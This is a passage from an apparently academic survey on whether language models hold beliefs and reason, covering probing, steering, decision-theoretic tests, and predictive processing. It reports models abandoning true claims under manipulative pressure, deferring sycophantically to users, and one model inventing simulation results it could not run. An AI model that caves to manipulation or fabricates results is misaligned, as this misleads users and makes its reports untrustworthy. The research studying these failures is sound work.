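| Use | The model relies on it, as one would rely on a belief, to decide what to write |

Azaria and Mitchell's probes relied only on accuracy, and those of Burns and colleagues only on a form of coherence. Uniformity, which means tracking truth in the same way across subjects, is partly a convenience for researchers. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but researchers would then find it hard to discover what it believes about a new one.

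Use is the hardest standard to test, because what a system does with a belief also depends on its aims, and true beliefs are useful to both honest speakers and liars. In one example, a model has to advise someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using that state.

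*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes later experiments that partly overcame the problem with negation. One group concluded that model activations contain two relevant directions. The first separates true from false statements in general, while the second depends on whether the sentence is positive or negated. This could explain the earlier failures, because a probe trained only on positive sentences cannot separate the two directions.

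Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards to the residual stream and to individual attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering their activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, which supports the claim that they meet the standard of use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked consistently across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for individual attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays.

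The moderate result for coherence is the main weakness, because coherence would let researchers say that a model represents the world in one particular way. If a state marks "seven is larger than two" as true and "two is smaller than seven" as doubtful, it is unclear what the model believes about the two numbers.

Evidence that a model uses an internal belief is more convincing when the behaviour goes beyond answering "true" or "false". *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that steering a model's internal belief about whether its answer was correct changed whether it retracted the answer. A model was also more likely to try to check an answer it internally represented as wrong. People use their beliefs in much the same way when they stop halfway through a sentence because they realise it is wrong.

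### Belief or acceptance

A state can guide behaviour without being a belief. A defence lawyer may treat a client as innocent throughout a trial while privately thinking otherwise. Philosophers call this acceptance. It depends on a person's goals, so the lawyer can drop it outside court, whereas a belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across settings.

Friedman and Duede argue that probes cannot yet distinguish belief from acceptance. Like a belief, an accepted statement can influence what a system writes, turn up in many subjects and be fairly consistent with other accepted statements, so it could meet much the same standards.

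An experiment by Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, illustrates the difficulty. The researchers asked models factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, often after a false claim that it is New York. While a model reasoned about its answer, they repeatedly copied its activations into a second run of the model, which then described them in words. They recorded how often each of the two competing answers appeared in these descriptions and subtracted one share from the other. A positive score means that the true answer appeared more often, and a negative score that the false one did. These are the median scores for two models:

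| What came before the question | Gemma-3 27B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A harmless mention, such as "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

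When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues strengthened one of the two answers in the model's activations, the model chose that answer in 67 to 85% of cases, so these internal states influence its decisions. But the researchers define a belief as whatever guides the answer, even if the model does not hold it to be true, so their definition includes acceptance.

The scores show signs of both attitudes. The false answer was stronger when it came from an encyclopedia than when it came from Reddit, as one would expect of a belief that responds to evidence. It was stronger still when the model was instructed to treat the user as authoritative. That instruction provides no evidence about France, but it would strengthen the false answer in a model that simply goes along with the user.

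Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start by observing behaviour under many different prompts, instructions, tools and conversation histories. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience: someone who studied only an ostrich feather would never discover that birds fly. Their argument shows that internal evidence is not enough, but such evidence can still be useful. Researchers could read the same internal state while varying what is at stake. If the state stayed the same while the model's answers shifted to please the user, it would be a good candidate for a belief that behaviour alone would not have revealed.

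### One number that predicts sixteen answers

A researcher could find out which of two people thinks rain is more likely by offering them both bets on it. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that this would work with models, which cannot receive the winnings and may not care about money. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) simply told models what the payoffs were and checked whether the models' decisions were consistent with each other.

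The study used 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and judged whether a certain player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

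For each case, the researchers used 16 prompts. In three, they asked the model how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a verbal rating. In the other 13, they asked it to make a decision, such as whether to test the patient. For some of these decisions they specified a probability above which the model should act, for some they specified how bad each kind of mistake would be, and for others they offered a bet. Many of these prompts were equivalent. For example, a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it does not is worth taking whenever the event's probability is above 1/3, and someone who considers missing the disease twice as bad as a false alarm should also act above 1/3.

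If a model has a definite degree of belief about each case, a single hidden number should predict all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder estimated that number from some of the answers and used it to predict others. To predict decisions across different kinds of prompt, they used this formula:

logit(chance of acting) = α + β × [logit(belief) − logit(threshold)]

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds. The threshold is the probability above which acting is worthwhile, α is a general leaning towards or against acting, and β measures how strictly the model follows the threshold.

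Suppose a model's degree of belief is 0.6, the threshold is 1/3, α is 0 and β is 2. A belief of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5, and a threshold of 1/3 to odds of 0.5, so the belief's odds are three times as high. Because β is 2, this ratio is squared, which makes the odds of acting 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. Other values give different chances:

| Degree of belief | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
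| 0.2 | 33% | 20% | 3% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 90% | 99.6% |

A model with β = 2 turns down a good bet one time in ten, so a single inconsistent decision does not show that it lacks a belief. If β were 0, its decisions would not depend on its belief.

The method worked well for the most capable of the nine models. When a model's answers to two cases really differed, the hidden number put the cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for the weaker models were much worse. The formula also predicted the best models' answers when the researchers fitted it on two areas and two kinds of prompt and tested it on the third of each. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

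For the best models, the answer to one question about probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were often less willing to act when a prompt presented a choice as a bet than when an equivalent prompt stated a threshold. Smolin and Wilder suggest that some of these models still have degrees of belief but do not consistently convert them into the probabilities and payoffs in the prompts.

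This is the best behavioural evidence so far that capable models act as if they had beliefs. It also addresses part of Goldstein and Levinstein's doubt about dispositions to act, because the models' decisions followed the payoffs across very different situations. However, the prompts supplied the goals, so the results do not show that the models have stable goals of their own. A medical calculator that computed a patient's risk and compared it with a threshold would also pass the kidney test. An interpretationist can reply that the calculator does this for only one disease, while the models did it for patients, games and experiments described in ordinary language. That reply will not satisfy someone who thinks belief requires a particular kind of internal state, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

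### Beliefs that give way under pressure

A belief should also last unless there is a reason to change it. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in response to strong evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models can meet this requirement even though their parameters stay fixed after training, because models also learn from the text of a conversation. A model often does better on a task after a user gives it several examples, and one study found that GPT-2 learned from such examples much as an ideal reasoner using Bayes' rule would.

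Models may change their answers too easily. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested five claims that they expected a model to defend: that the Earth is not flat, that the Moon landings were real, that evolution is true, that Barcelona is not the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 is not 5. Most of these claims underpin many other beliefs. Someone who stopped believing in the Moon landings, for example, would have to explain away much of the historical record.

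The researchers appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the models only repeat their training data, used their earlier concessions against them and criticised how they argued. They gave the models no evidence against the claims. All eight models from 2025 eventually gave in, usually within three to eight turns. After one appeal to trust, DeepSeek Reasoner wrote "Just you and me. The Earth is flat." Eight newer models, tested in February 2026, often resisted emotional pressure and pointed out the manipulation, but they also gave in eventually, typically after philosophical arguments. Once a model conceded that it could not prove its reasoning reliable without relying on that reasoning, the researchers argued that it had no right to reject any particular claim.

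People cannot easily answer such arguments either. Most would probably admit that they cannot prove they are not dreaming, and go on believing that they have hands. Sokol and colleagues report that when models gave in, none conceded the argument and kept the belief in this way. The models kept a claim only as long as they could answer the latest argument, so the researchers describe their commitments as "argument all the way down".

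The test was very strict, however. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so even once, and they counted suspending judgment as giving way. They did not test people in the same way, or compare these claims with less important ones. The models might also have been playing along. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling models to adopt the false claim sincerely, but a model trained to follow instructions might obey that one in words only.

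One way to test whether a model believes a claim is to ask about something that depends on the claim without mentioning it. A model that had really come to believe in a flat Earth should give a different distance from Sydney to Santiago. GPT-4o went on to describe a sun that circles like a lamp and ships that fade into haze, but a novelist could write the same things without believing them. Sokol and colleagues suggest reading the model's internal state when it starts to agree. If that state still marked "the Earth is flat" as false, the model would have changed what it said but not what it believed.

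### Who would hold the beliefs

A model can tell one user that the Earth is flat, because that user has just persuaded it, while telling another user that the Earth is not flat. The belief might belong to the trained network, which is the same in both conversations. It might instead belong to a single conversation, meaning the network together with the text it has processed so far, or to a persona, a character that the network can take on in many conversations. David Chalmers has written about which of these has the belief, as have Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, who connect the question with directions in a model's activations that correspond to personas.

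The choice affects how to interpret the experiments. If the believer is a single conversation, a model that gives in to an argument has changed its mind, and a new conversation starts with a new believer that has not encountered the argument. If the believer is the network, it has contradictory dispositions at once, which makes it harder to say what it believes. Goldstein and Levinstein think that questions about representation mainly concern the network, whereas questions about dispositions to act mainly concern the chatbot built from it. On that view, a full account of a model's beliefs has to cover both the network and the chatbot.

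Smolin and Wilder measured part of the difference. They took 30 cases from each area and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times without stating a probability. They then had the model continue each piece of reasoning several times and give the probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A model can therefore reach different beliefs about the same patient in different conversations because its reasoning took a different course.

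Smolin and Wilder could still usually predict decisions in one conversation fairly well from answers in another about the same case, though answers from the same conversation were better predictors. The trained network seems to provide a shared starting point, from which the model's view develops differently in each conversation. They did not test personas, but other researchers could use their method to do so by having one model answer the 16 prompts as a cautious doctor and then as a reckless gambler. The researchers could then check whether the two characters differ in how likely they think the disease is or only in when they are willing to act.

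## Arguments that models do not think, or think only by association

Most of the time, people draw conclusions that their evidence supports. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, hold that thinkers are rational in this way by nature, and they use the idea to argue that language models have no thoughts at all:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
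3. Therefore, language models do not think.

The conclusion follows from the premises, since a model that thought would have to be both rational and not rational. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reject the argument in *How LLMs Might Think*, but they suspect that if models think, they think only by association.

Here, a thinker counts as rational if most of its inferences are correct, meaning that the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it arrives at. People meet this standard despite the many biases that psychologists have documented. According to Stoljar and Zhang, a model would not, because its starting beliefs would be about patterns of tokens and its conclusions about the world. For example, it might infer that the ground is wet from the belief that the word "wet" often follows "it rained, so the ground is". Philosophers call this mistake a use–mention fallacy. It confuses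 a word with what the word stands for, as if someone concluded that whales are small because "whale" is a short word.

### Evidence about words, conclusions about the world

However, facts about words can be good evidence about other things. A historian who finds that a village's diaries mention floods every spring has evidence that the village flooded. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that the historian also believes diaries describe real events, and that a model may have no such belief.

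It is also doubtful that a model's starting beliefs would all be about tokens. When researchers replaced Claude's internal state for Texas with the one for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If those states are about the two places, the model went from one thought about the world to another, without having to start from beliefs about tokens. Whether training on text alone can make a state be about Texas is a separate dispute.

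Stoljar and Zhang concede that a model's conclusions might be about words too, in which case its inferences could be correct, but only as inferences about tokens. They think this does little to help defenders of models. But a system that thinks only about tokens is still thinking, so on this reading the argument shows at most that models do not think about the world.

Researchers can also test directly whether models respond correctly to evidence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds of fictional proteins, so that no training text could contain the answers. They told each model how likely each of eight protein classes was and how likely each class was to produce various experimental results. The model then chose up to six experiments, saw the results and updated its probabilities. Without a chain of thought, models strayed far from Bayes' rule, and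 their final probability for the correct class was on average over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner's. With a chain of thought, newer models came close to the exact answers, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal reasoner.

A harder version required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this but had no way to run one, so it made up the results. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

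These results count against the claim that models never respond correctly to evidence, but they don't show that the models understood what they were calculating, since a spreadsheet can also apply Bayes' rule. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that a system's agreement with the rule in controlled tasks also doesn't show that it acquired the content of those tasks from experience.

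### Can a thinker be irrational?

Stoljar and Zhang defend the premise that thinkers are rational by imagining someone who never responds correctly to evidence. They say it would be better to assume that this individual is not a thinker than to assume that they are an extremely irrational one.

Gottlieb and colleagues disagree. They argue that being irrational means making incorrect inferences, which are still inferences, and that making inferences is a way of thinking. A teacher who marks a step in a pupil's proof as wrong still accepts that the pupil made an inference.

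This is convincing for single mistakes, but the teacher has plenty of other evidence that the pupil can reason. If a system got everything wrong, it would be unclear why its changes of state should count as inferences, and an interpretationist would have no reason to attribute beliefs to it. The reply therefore needs an account of what, other than correctness, makes something an inference.

A rock is neither rational nor irrational, because it makes no inferences, good or bad. Gottlieb and colleagues call such things arational. They think some minds might be arational too, moving from one thought to another without inferring anything.

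### Thinking by association

The thought of Paris may bring France to mind simply because the two are linked in memory. A person can have such a link without judging anything to be true. For example, the word "unscrupulous" may make someone think of lawyers even if they don't believe that lawyers are unscrupulous.

Associations are also hard to change by argument. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a fish dish, may feel ill at the smell of it even after learning that the real cause was poison. Two procedures, extinction and counterconditioning, do weaken associations. In extinction, one half of a pair keeps appearing without the other. A dog that salivates at a bell, for example, will eventually stop if no food follows. Counterconditioning attaches an opposite value to something, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. An inference, by contrast, can change as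 soon as a person learns a relevant fact. Someone who infers from wet grass that it rained will usually reconsider on seeing a sprinkler.

Gottlieb and colleagues use this difference as a test. A transition between two thoughts is probably associative if extinction and counterconditioning can change it directly and reasons cannot. They then consider how people change a model's behavior.

They think further pretraining resembles extinction. A model trained only on the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will continue "sleep" with "furiously", but after enough training on Wikipedia it will prefer "peacefully". They think training on human preferences resembles counterconditioning, because low scores teach a model to stop writing things like "that's a stupid question". Raising the temperature does not target any particular transition, and they compare it to an electrode that makes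 a person think of food whenever that person does mathematics, which would reveal nothing about how the person normally thinks.

The test may show how a mechanism changes during training but not how it works. The small network that learned modular addition did so from repeated examples, and only more training or direct editing could change its method. By this test, its transitions would probably count as associative, even though it applies one formula to every sum. Similarly, a pupil may learn a rule of logic from a teacher's red marks.

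### Evidence given in a conversation

Gottlieb and colleagues regard conversation as the hardest case for their view. A user can tell a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, and the model may stop calling it the capital of Texas. A model can also learn a pattern from a few examples. Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, it will pair 4 with 9. They accept that this looks like learning and not much like association.

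They reply that a conversation does not change a model's parameters. For a fact to change someone's thinking rationally, it has to become that person's own reason. Good health is a reason to eat vegetables, but a child who eats them only to please a parent is not acting for that reason. A fact can become someone's reason only if they believe it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its parameters, so it cannot come to believe during a conversation that Baltimore is not in Texas, and therefore cannot respond to that fact as a reason.

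They also consider whether a conversation could change a model's thinking rationally by directing its attention. But on the account they use, attention can be rational or irrational only when an inference controls it, so to show that the change was rational, one would already have to know that models make inferences.

The weakest step is the claim that a conversation cannot create a belief. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count both lasting beliefs and momentary judgements as thoughts. A driver who reads "bridge closed" turns round because of what the sign says, even if she forgets it within an hour. A model's activations change as it reads, and they affect its answers. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) and *Stories in Space* (2026) both describe learning from context as a change in belief that leaves the parameters unchanged,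 though they use "belief" in a technical, probabilistic sense.

The argument also has a logical problem. It requires that only extinction and counterconditioning can change a model's transitions, but Gottlieb and colleagues accept that conversation seems to be neither. If conversation changes the transitions at all, rationally or not, the requirement fails. Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that conversation may not really change them. But the model's output about Baltimore does change, and they also used changes in output as evidence that training works.

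*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) comes close to a direct test of whether models think only by association. People and models saw four invented words, such as "baf" and "zir", and chose "left" or "right" for each. Correct choices earned $5 or $25, and wrong ones earned nothing. Occasionally, the experiment reversed the correct choice for every word without warning. A learner with a separate association for each word would have to relearn all four, while one who inferred that the rules had changed could, after one mistake, choose correctly even for words that had not come up since the reversal.

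In the sessions that showed this rapid change, people were right more than 90% of the time immediately after the first mistake, and models about 80%. These averages are partly a result of selection, because Zeng and Wang chose the sessions by their accuracy at that point. The frequency of such sessions is more informative. Guessing would have produced them at most about 5% of the time, while open models produced them 16% of the time. People produced them significantly more often than models did.

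When models did change this quickly, extinction could not explain it, because nobody had paired the other words with new answers. Further training on similar tasks raised the share of sessions with this quick change to 76%. This training might have taught the models a habit of reversing every answer after a mistake, but a habit that applies to any word is very close to a rule. In another experiment, Zeng and Wang trained models' activations so that the difference between the two sets of rules took a similar form across conditions. This raised the share to 43%, which suggests that the models used an internal state that tracked the current rules.

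Models still learn unevenly from context. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), models received a stated rate and then new evidence. No amount of evidence changed their estimate when they were asked one question, but when they were asked another with the same correct answer, they gave the stated rate the weight of 54 observations. Larger models did no better. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) found that, depending on their earlier training, some small transformers given pairs in context, such as A before B and B before C, only matched and copied the pairs, while others could also infer that A comes before C.

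Filbry and colleagues found another difference between a conversation and the network behind it. They tested three models for inconsistent probabilities, such as 0.6 for one outcome and 0.5 for the only alternative. Inconsistencies were common across separate conversations in all three models. Within a single conversation, they appeared in 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. If the thinker is a single conversation, it can therefore be fairly rational even when the network as a whole is not. That makes it odd to look for evidence of reasoning only in changes to the parameters.

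### Three accounts of inference

Whether any of this counts as inference depends on what inference requires. On Boghossian's demanding account, someone who infers from last night's rain that the ground is wet must take the rain to support that conclusion and draw it for that reason. This is why we can hold people responsible for reasoning badly. But Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that this requirement cannot explain all the knowledge people gain by inference, and that an account of inference does not need it.

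The evidence that models infer is weak by Boghossian's standard. A model can write "this follows because", but its explanations of its own reasoning can be wrong, as Claude's was when it explained how it had added two numbers. Researchers would need to find an internal state that represents one claim as supporting another, and show that the model's conclusion depends on that state.

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum give a less demanding account, in which an inference is a transition between thoughts that follows a formal rule built into the system, whether or not the thinker is aware of the rule. For example, a rule can take a thinker from "the chair is black" and "if the chair is black, it shows dust" to "the chair shows dust". The same rule works for a couch, because it depends only on the form of the thoughts, which must have parts arranged as in a sentence. A mind or a model can have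 such a rule and still often fail to follow it because something interferes.

Gottlieb and colleagues cite studies that found little sign of this kind of structure in transformers. Millière and Buckner describe contrary evidence. One transformer learned to trace variables through short programs, such as one that sets a to 5 and then sets b equal to a. It relied on shallow shortcuts at first but later developed a mechanism that worked for any variable and value. In ordinary language models, researchers have found a circuit that handles syllogisms regardless of their content, although the model's knowledge of the world can override it. For example, a model might reject the valid argument that all birds fly, penguins are birds, and so penguins fly. On this account, small transformers come close to making inferences, and large models may make some.

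Cameron Buckner's account is the most permissive, because it treats inference as a refined form of association, in which a thinker judges that a new case belongs with earlier ones. Lions do not usually hunt giraffes, which can kill them with a kick, but some lions in the Selous Game Reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. On this account, a lioness that recognises such a situation makes an inference, even though she has no words and follows no formal rule. She can also infer badly, for example by attacking a giraffe in sand slightly too shallow to trap it.

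Models probably meet Buckner's standard for inference when they generalise flexibly to new cases instead of repeating memorised responses. People's everyday reasoning, which also depends heavily on content, fits the standard well too. On this account, models could work only by association and still infer. Gottlieb and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between association and inference may not be sharp, but their conclusion matters only if there is some boundary.

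The three accounts differ on whether Claude is making an inference when it gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Boghossian's account requires that Claude take Dallas's location to support the answer, which nobody has shown. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, it depends on whether a formal rule produces the second step or "Texas" and "capital" together simply activate "Austin". The switch to Sacramento fits either explanation. On Buckner's account, handling different states in the same flexible way is already good evidence of inference.

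### Language models as inner speech

In the draft essay *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner argues that it is a mistake to look for a complete thinker in a language model. Models trained only to predict text do not resemble one person, because they blend the views of millions of writers into what Buckner calls "agent smoothies". They also lack lasting personal memories, stable goals, emotional reactions and an imagination in which to picture new situations. If a user insults such a model, it may reply angrily, but once the insult is deleted from the text, no trace of it remains.

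Buckner thinks a model is more like inner speech, the silent talk people use to guide themselves. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought young children's habit of talking to themselves helped them solve problems and later turned into inner speech, whereas Jean Piaget regarded it as immature conversation that they grow out of. For example, a child learning to tie shoelaces may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears to keep the steps in order. Later experiments suggest that adults also use language to solve problems. When adults had to repeat sentences, they became worse at finding their bearings when this required combining the shape of a room with other cues.

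Engineers have built systems like this. In Google's Inner Monologue robot, one program describes the scene in words, another reports whether an action succeeded, and a language model uses these reports to plan the next step. When the researchers made a block too heavy to lift, the model proposed finding a lighter one. Another system, Tree of Thoughts, has a model write several possible next steps and evaluate them before choosing one. In a game where players combine four numbers to make 24, the system succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 7.3% for GPT-4 alone.

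The strongest objection is that the difference between language models and whole agents has become less clear. Buckner limits the criticism to pure models such as GPT-3, but many current systems combine a model with images, tools and stored notes. Some functions that Buckner assigns to other parts of a mind also seem to occur inside the language model. For instance, Claude's J-space holds intermediate results that the model never writes down. Even a model without stable goals might also have thoughts.

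It is also uncertain whether a chain of thought works like inner speech. When people write out a proof, each step helps to produce the next. Millière and Buckner cite experiments that found surprisingly little relation between the validity of a model's written steps and the correctness of its answer. Some models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps.

### A case for thinking machines

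The blogger Masley (2026) defends the opposite conclusion in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*. Masley argues that human thinking mostly does not depend on consciousness, and that where it does, it needs only access consciousness, the availability of information across a system. Masley holds that current models can have access consciousness too, and thinks they have what real thinking and understanding require. Masley does not claim that models have experiences or can do everything people can.

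Masley blames much of the resistance to the idea that models think on "folk-Cartesianism", a mistaken picture of the human mind in which an inner observer watches and directs everything. If thinking required such an observer, neither machines nor people could think. Masley also defends using human terms for machines, on the grounds that nobody objects to saying a forklift lifts things and that "computer" was once a job title for people.

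The strongest objection is that good answers may not be enough to show that a model thinks. A forklift lifts a crate if the crate goes up, whatever the mechanism, but on many accounts, thinking also depends on how one state leads to the next. The Quanta Magazine essay on whether AI reasoning is "right for the wrong reasons" raises the same concern and warns that AI may seem to reason without doing so.

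Masley answers that most leading theories of the mind either imply that models can think or make it likely enough to take seriously. This is a reasonable reply to someone who is unsure which theory is right, but not to someone who has good reasons to accept Boghossian's. The reply is also easier to defend for thinking in general than for inference, since association is a form of thinking too.

Masley worries that people who believe AI cannot think conclude from this that it will never discover anything new. That conclusion is false whichever account of thinking is right. Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem would be just as correct if Claude had reached it purely by association.

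## How perception uses prediction

According to predictive processing, an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its model of the world when the predictions fail. Alexander therefore calls people "next-sense-datum" predictors, at the same level of description at which a language model is a next-token predictor. People who deny that language models think often say that the models merely predict, which assumes that human minds do something else. The objection also infers what happens inside a network from its training task, and that inference is weak. If predictive processing is right, the important differences between people and models must lie in what they predict, what their errors change and whether they can act.

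### Predictions down, errors up

The theory divides the brain's processing into levels. For speech, *A neuro-cognitive model of comprehension based on prediction and unification* puts sounds at the lowest level and meaning at the highest, with syllables, words and phrases in between. Each level predicts the activity of the level below. The lower level compares this prediction with the signal it receives and passes the difference, called the prediction error, back up. The higher level then changes its estimate to reduce the error.

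*Language Processing as Cue Integration* describes a computer model of vision that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built in 1999. In the model, downward connections carried predictions and upward connections carried only the remaining error. Some known properties of visual neurons emerged from this arrangement, including surround suppression, in which a neuron responds less to a pattern that continues beyond its own small patch of the image. The proposed explanation is that the surroundings make the pattern predictable, so there is little error to pass on.

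Some errors deserve more weight than others. The theory weights each error by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, so a reliable signal has high precision. Suppose someone expects a tree to be 10 metres away, with a precision of 1, but their eyes indicate 14 metres, with a precision of 3. The error is 4 metres, and the sensory signal has three quarters of the total precision:

estimate = 10 + 3 / (1 + 3) × (14 − 10) = 13

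In fog, the precision of the visual signal might fall to 1/3. The same error would then get a weight of a quarter, and the estimate would be 11 metres. Bayes' rule gives these same answers if both uncertainties follow a bell curve.

A network of neurons could find the answer without doing any division, by starting at 10 and adjusting the estimate until the two weighted errors balance. At 13, the estimate is 3 metres above the expectation, which has a precision of 1, and 1 metre below the sensed distance, which has a precision of 3. Multiplying each error by its precision gives 3 in both cases, and the errors are in opposite directions, so they cancel.

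The person can also walk towards the tree for a better look. The version of the theory that includes such actions is called active inference.

### The same steps in a language model

A language model in training also makes predictions and corrects its errors. After "So long and thanks for", the textbook model gave "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Suppose the training text continues with "the". The error for each token is its probability, minus 1 if that token came next. This gives +0.44 for "all", −0.67 for "the", +0.15 for "your" and +0.08 for "that". Training then adjusts the parameters so that "the" becomes more likely after similar texts.

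This error changes how the model will handle future texts, whereas the error about the tree changes what the person perceives now. The program stops computing errors when training ends, so an unlikely word from a user then changes only the model's activations.

The new activations can still contain a revised estimate. Shai and colleagues' small transformers, for example, tracked the probabilities of hidden states much as an ideal observer would. A system can revise an estimate without an explicit error signal. One can also calculate the distance to the tree as a weighted average, (1 × 10 + 3 × 14) / 4 = 13, without computing the error of 4. Models can also learn to give some sources more weight than others. A false claim influenced them more when it came from an encyclopedia than when it came from Reddit.

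| | Perceiver, according to the theory | Model in pretraining | Model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Sensory signals, at several levels at once | The next token | The next token |
| What an error changes | The current estimate and, through learning, later predictions | The parameters | Nothing directly, but new tokens change the activations |
| When the change happens | During perception | After each batch of text | As the model reads each token |
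| Whether it can act to get new input | Yes | No | Only if it can ask questions or use tools |

Another difference is that when a model writes, its next input is its own output, so nothing outside the model can prove its prediction wrong. A person who expects the tree to be 10 metres away can be proved wrong, because the expectation does not change where the tree is.

### Matching brains with language models

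Predictive processing began as a theory of vision, and its extension to language is more controversial. Much of the recent evidence comes from comparing brain activity with the activations of language models. Researchers play a story to people and give the same text to a model. They fit a formula that predicts the brain signal for each word from the model's activations, and test it on parts of the story they left out of the fitting. They usually report the fit as a correlation between the predicted and actual signals.

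Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 neural networks with brain data and found that networks that were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain data better. Scientific American's *The Brain Guesses What Word Comes Ne-* reported this as a sign that prediction is central to how people understand language.

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for direct evidence of prediction in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. They first asked 50 people to guess every word of a 30-minute podcast from the ten words before it. On average, people guessed 28% of the words correctly, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". GPT-2 mostly gave high probabilities to the words that people found easy to guess (r = 0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

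Nine patients with epilepsy, who had 1,339 electrodes on their brains, then listened to the podcast without being asked to guess anything. The researchers represented each word as a word vector, a fixed list of numbers that reflects which words it tends to occur with. They could use a word's vector to predict the patients' brain activity better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong next word, brain activity matched the predicted word before the next word began and the actual word afterwards. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, activity was also higher for words to which GPT-2 had assigned a lower probability.

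GPT-2's activations, which depend on context, were more useful than fixed vectors for identifying words from brain activity. The activations scored 0.74 and the fixed vectors 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that the brain, like the model, represents a word differently in different contexts.

### Other explanations of the match

A model might match the brain because both predict words, or because both contain information that is useful for many language tasks. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, compared these explanations using brain scans of five people who had listened to about five hours of stories. They took 97 sets of activations and word vectors from various language systems, measured how well each set matched the brain, and checked what else it was good for:

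| What the set was good at predicting | Correlation with its match to the brain |
|---|---|
| The next word | 0.847 |
| The other sets in general | 0.864 |
| The activations of an English-to-German translation model | 0.780 |

Antonello and Huth think all three correlations more likely arise because some sets contain more general information about language than others. If the first correlation showed that the brain's goal is to predict words, the third would suggest that its goal is to translate English into German, yet none of the five people spoke fluent German.

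They also compared the layers of GPT-2. The last layer is the best at predicting the next word, but a layer between 60% and 80% of the way through the network matched the brain best. In the smaller version of GPT-2, the ninth of its 12 layers explained everything about the brain scans that the last layer did. This counts against the idea that the scans show predictions of specific words. However, the scanner took only one picture every two seconds, so it could have missed predictions that last a fraction of a second. The brain might also predict meanings instead of exact words.

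Goldstein and colleagues' recordings were fast enough to avoid the first problem, but their results have another possible explanation. "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so the vector for "Holmes" contains information about the word before it. A formula could use that information to estimate the brain's response to "Sherlock", even if the brain predicted nothing.

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested this with recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. They found the same signs of prediction as Goldstein and colleagues. A word's vector predicted brain activity before the word began, and predicted it better for predictable words, by 17%, 25% and 46% in the three listeners. The absolute differences were small, with correlations rising by only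 0.004 to 0.011.

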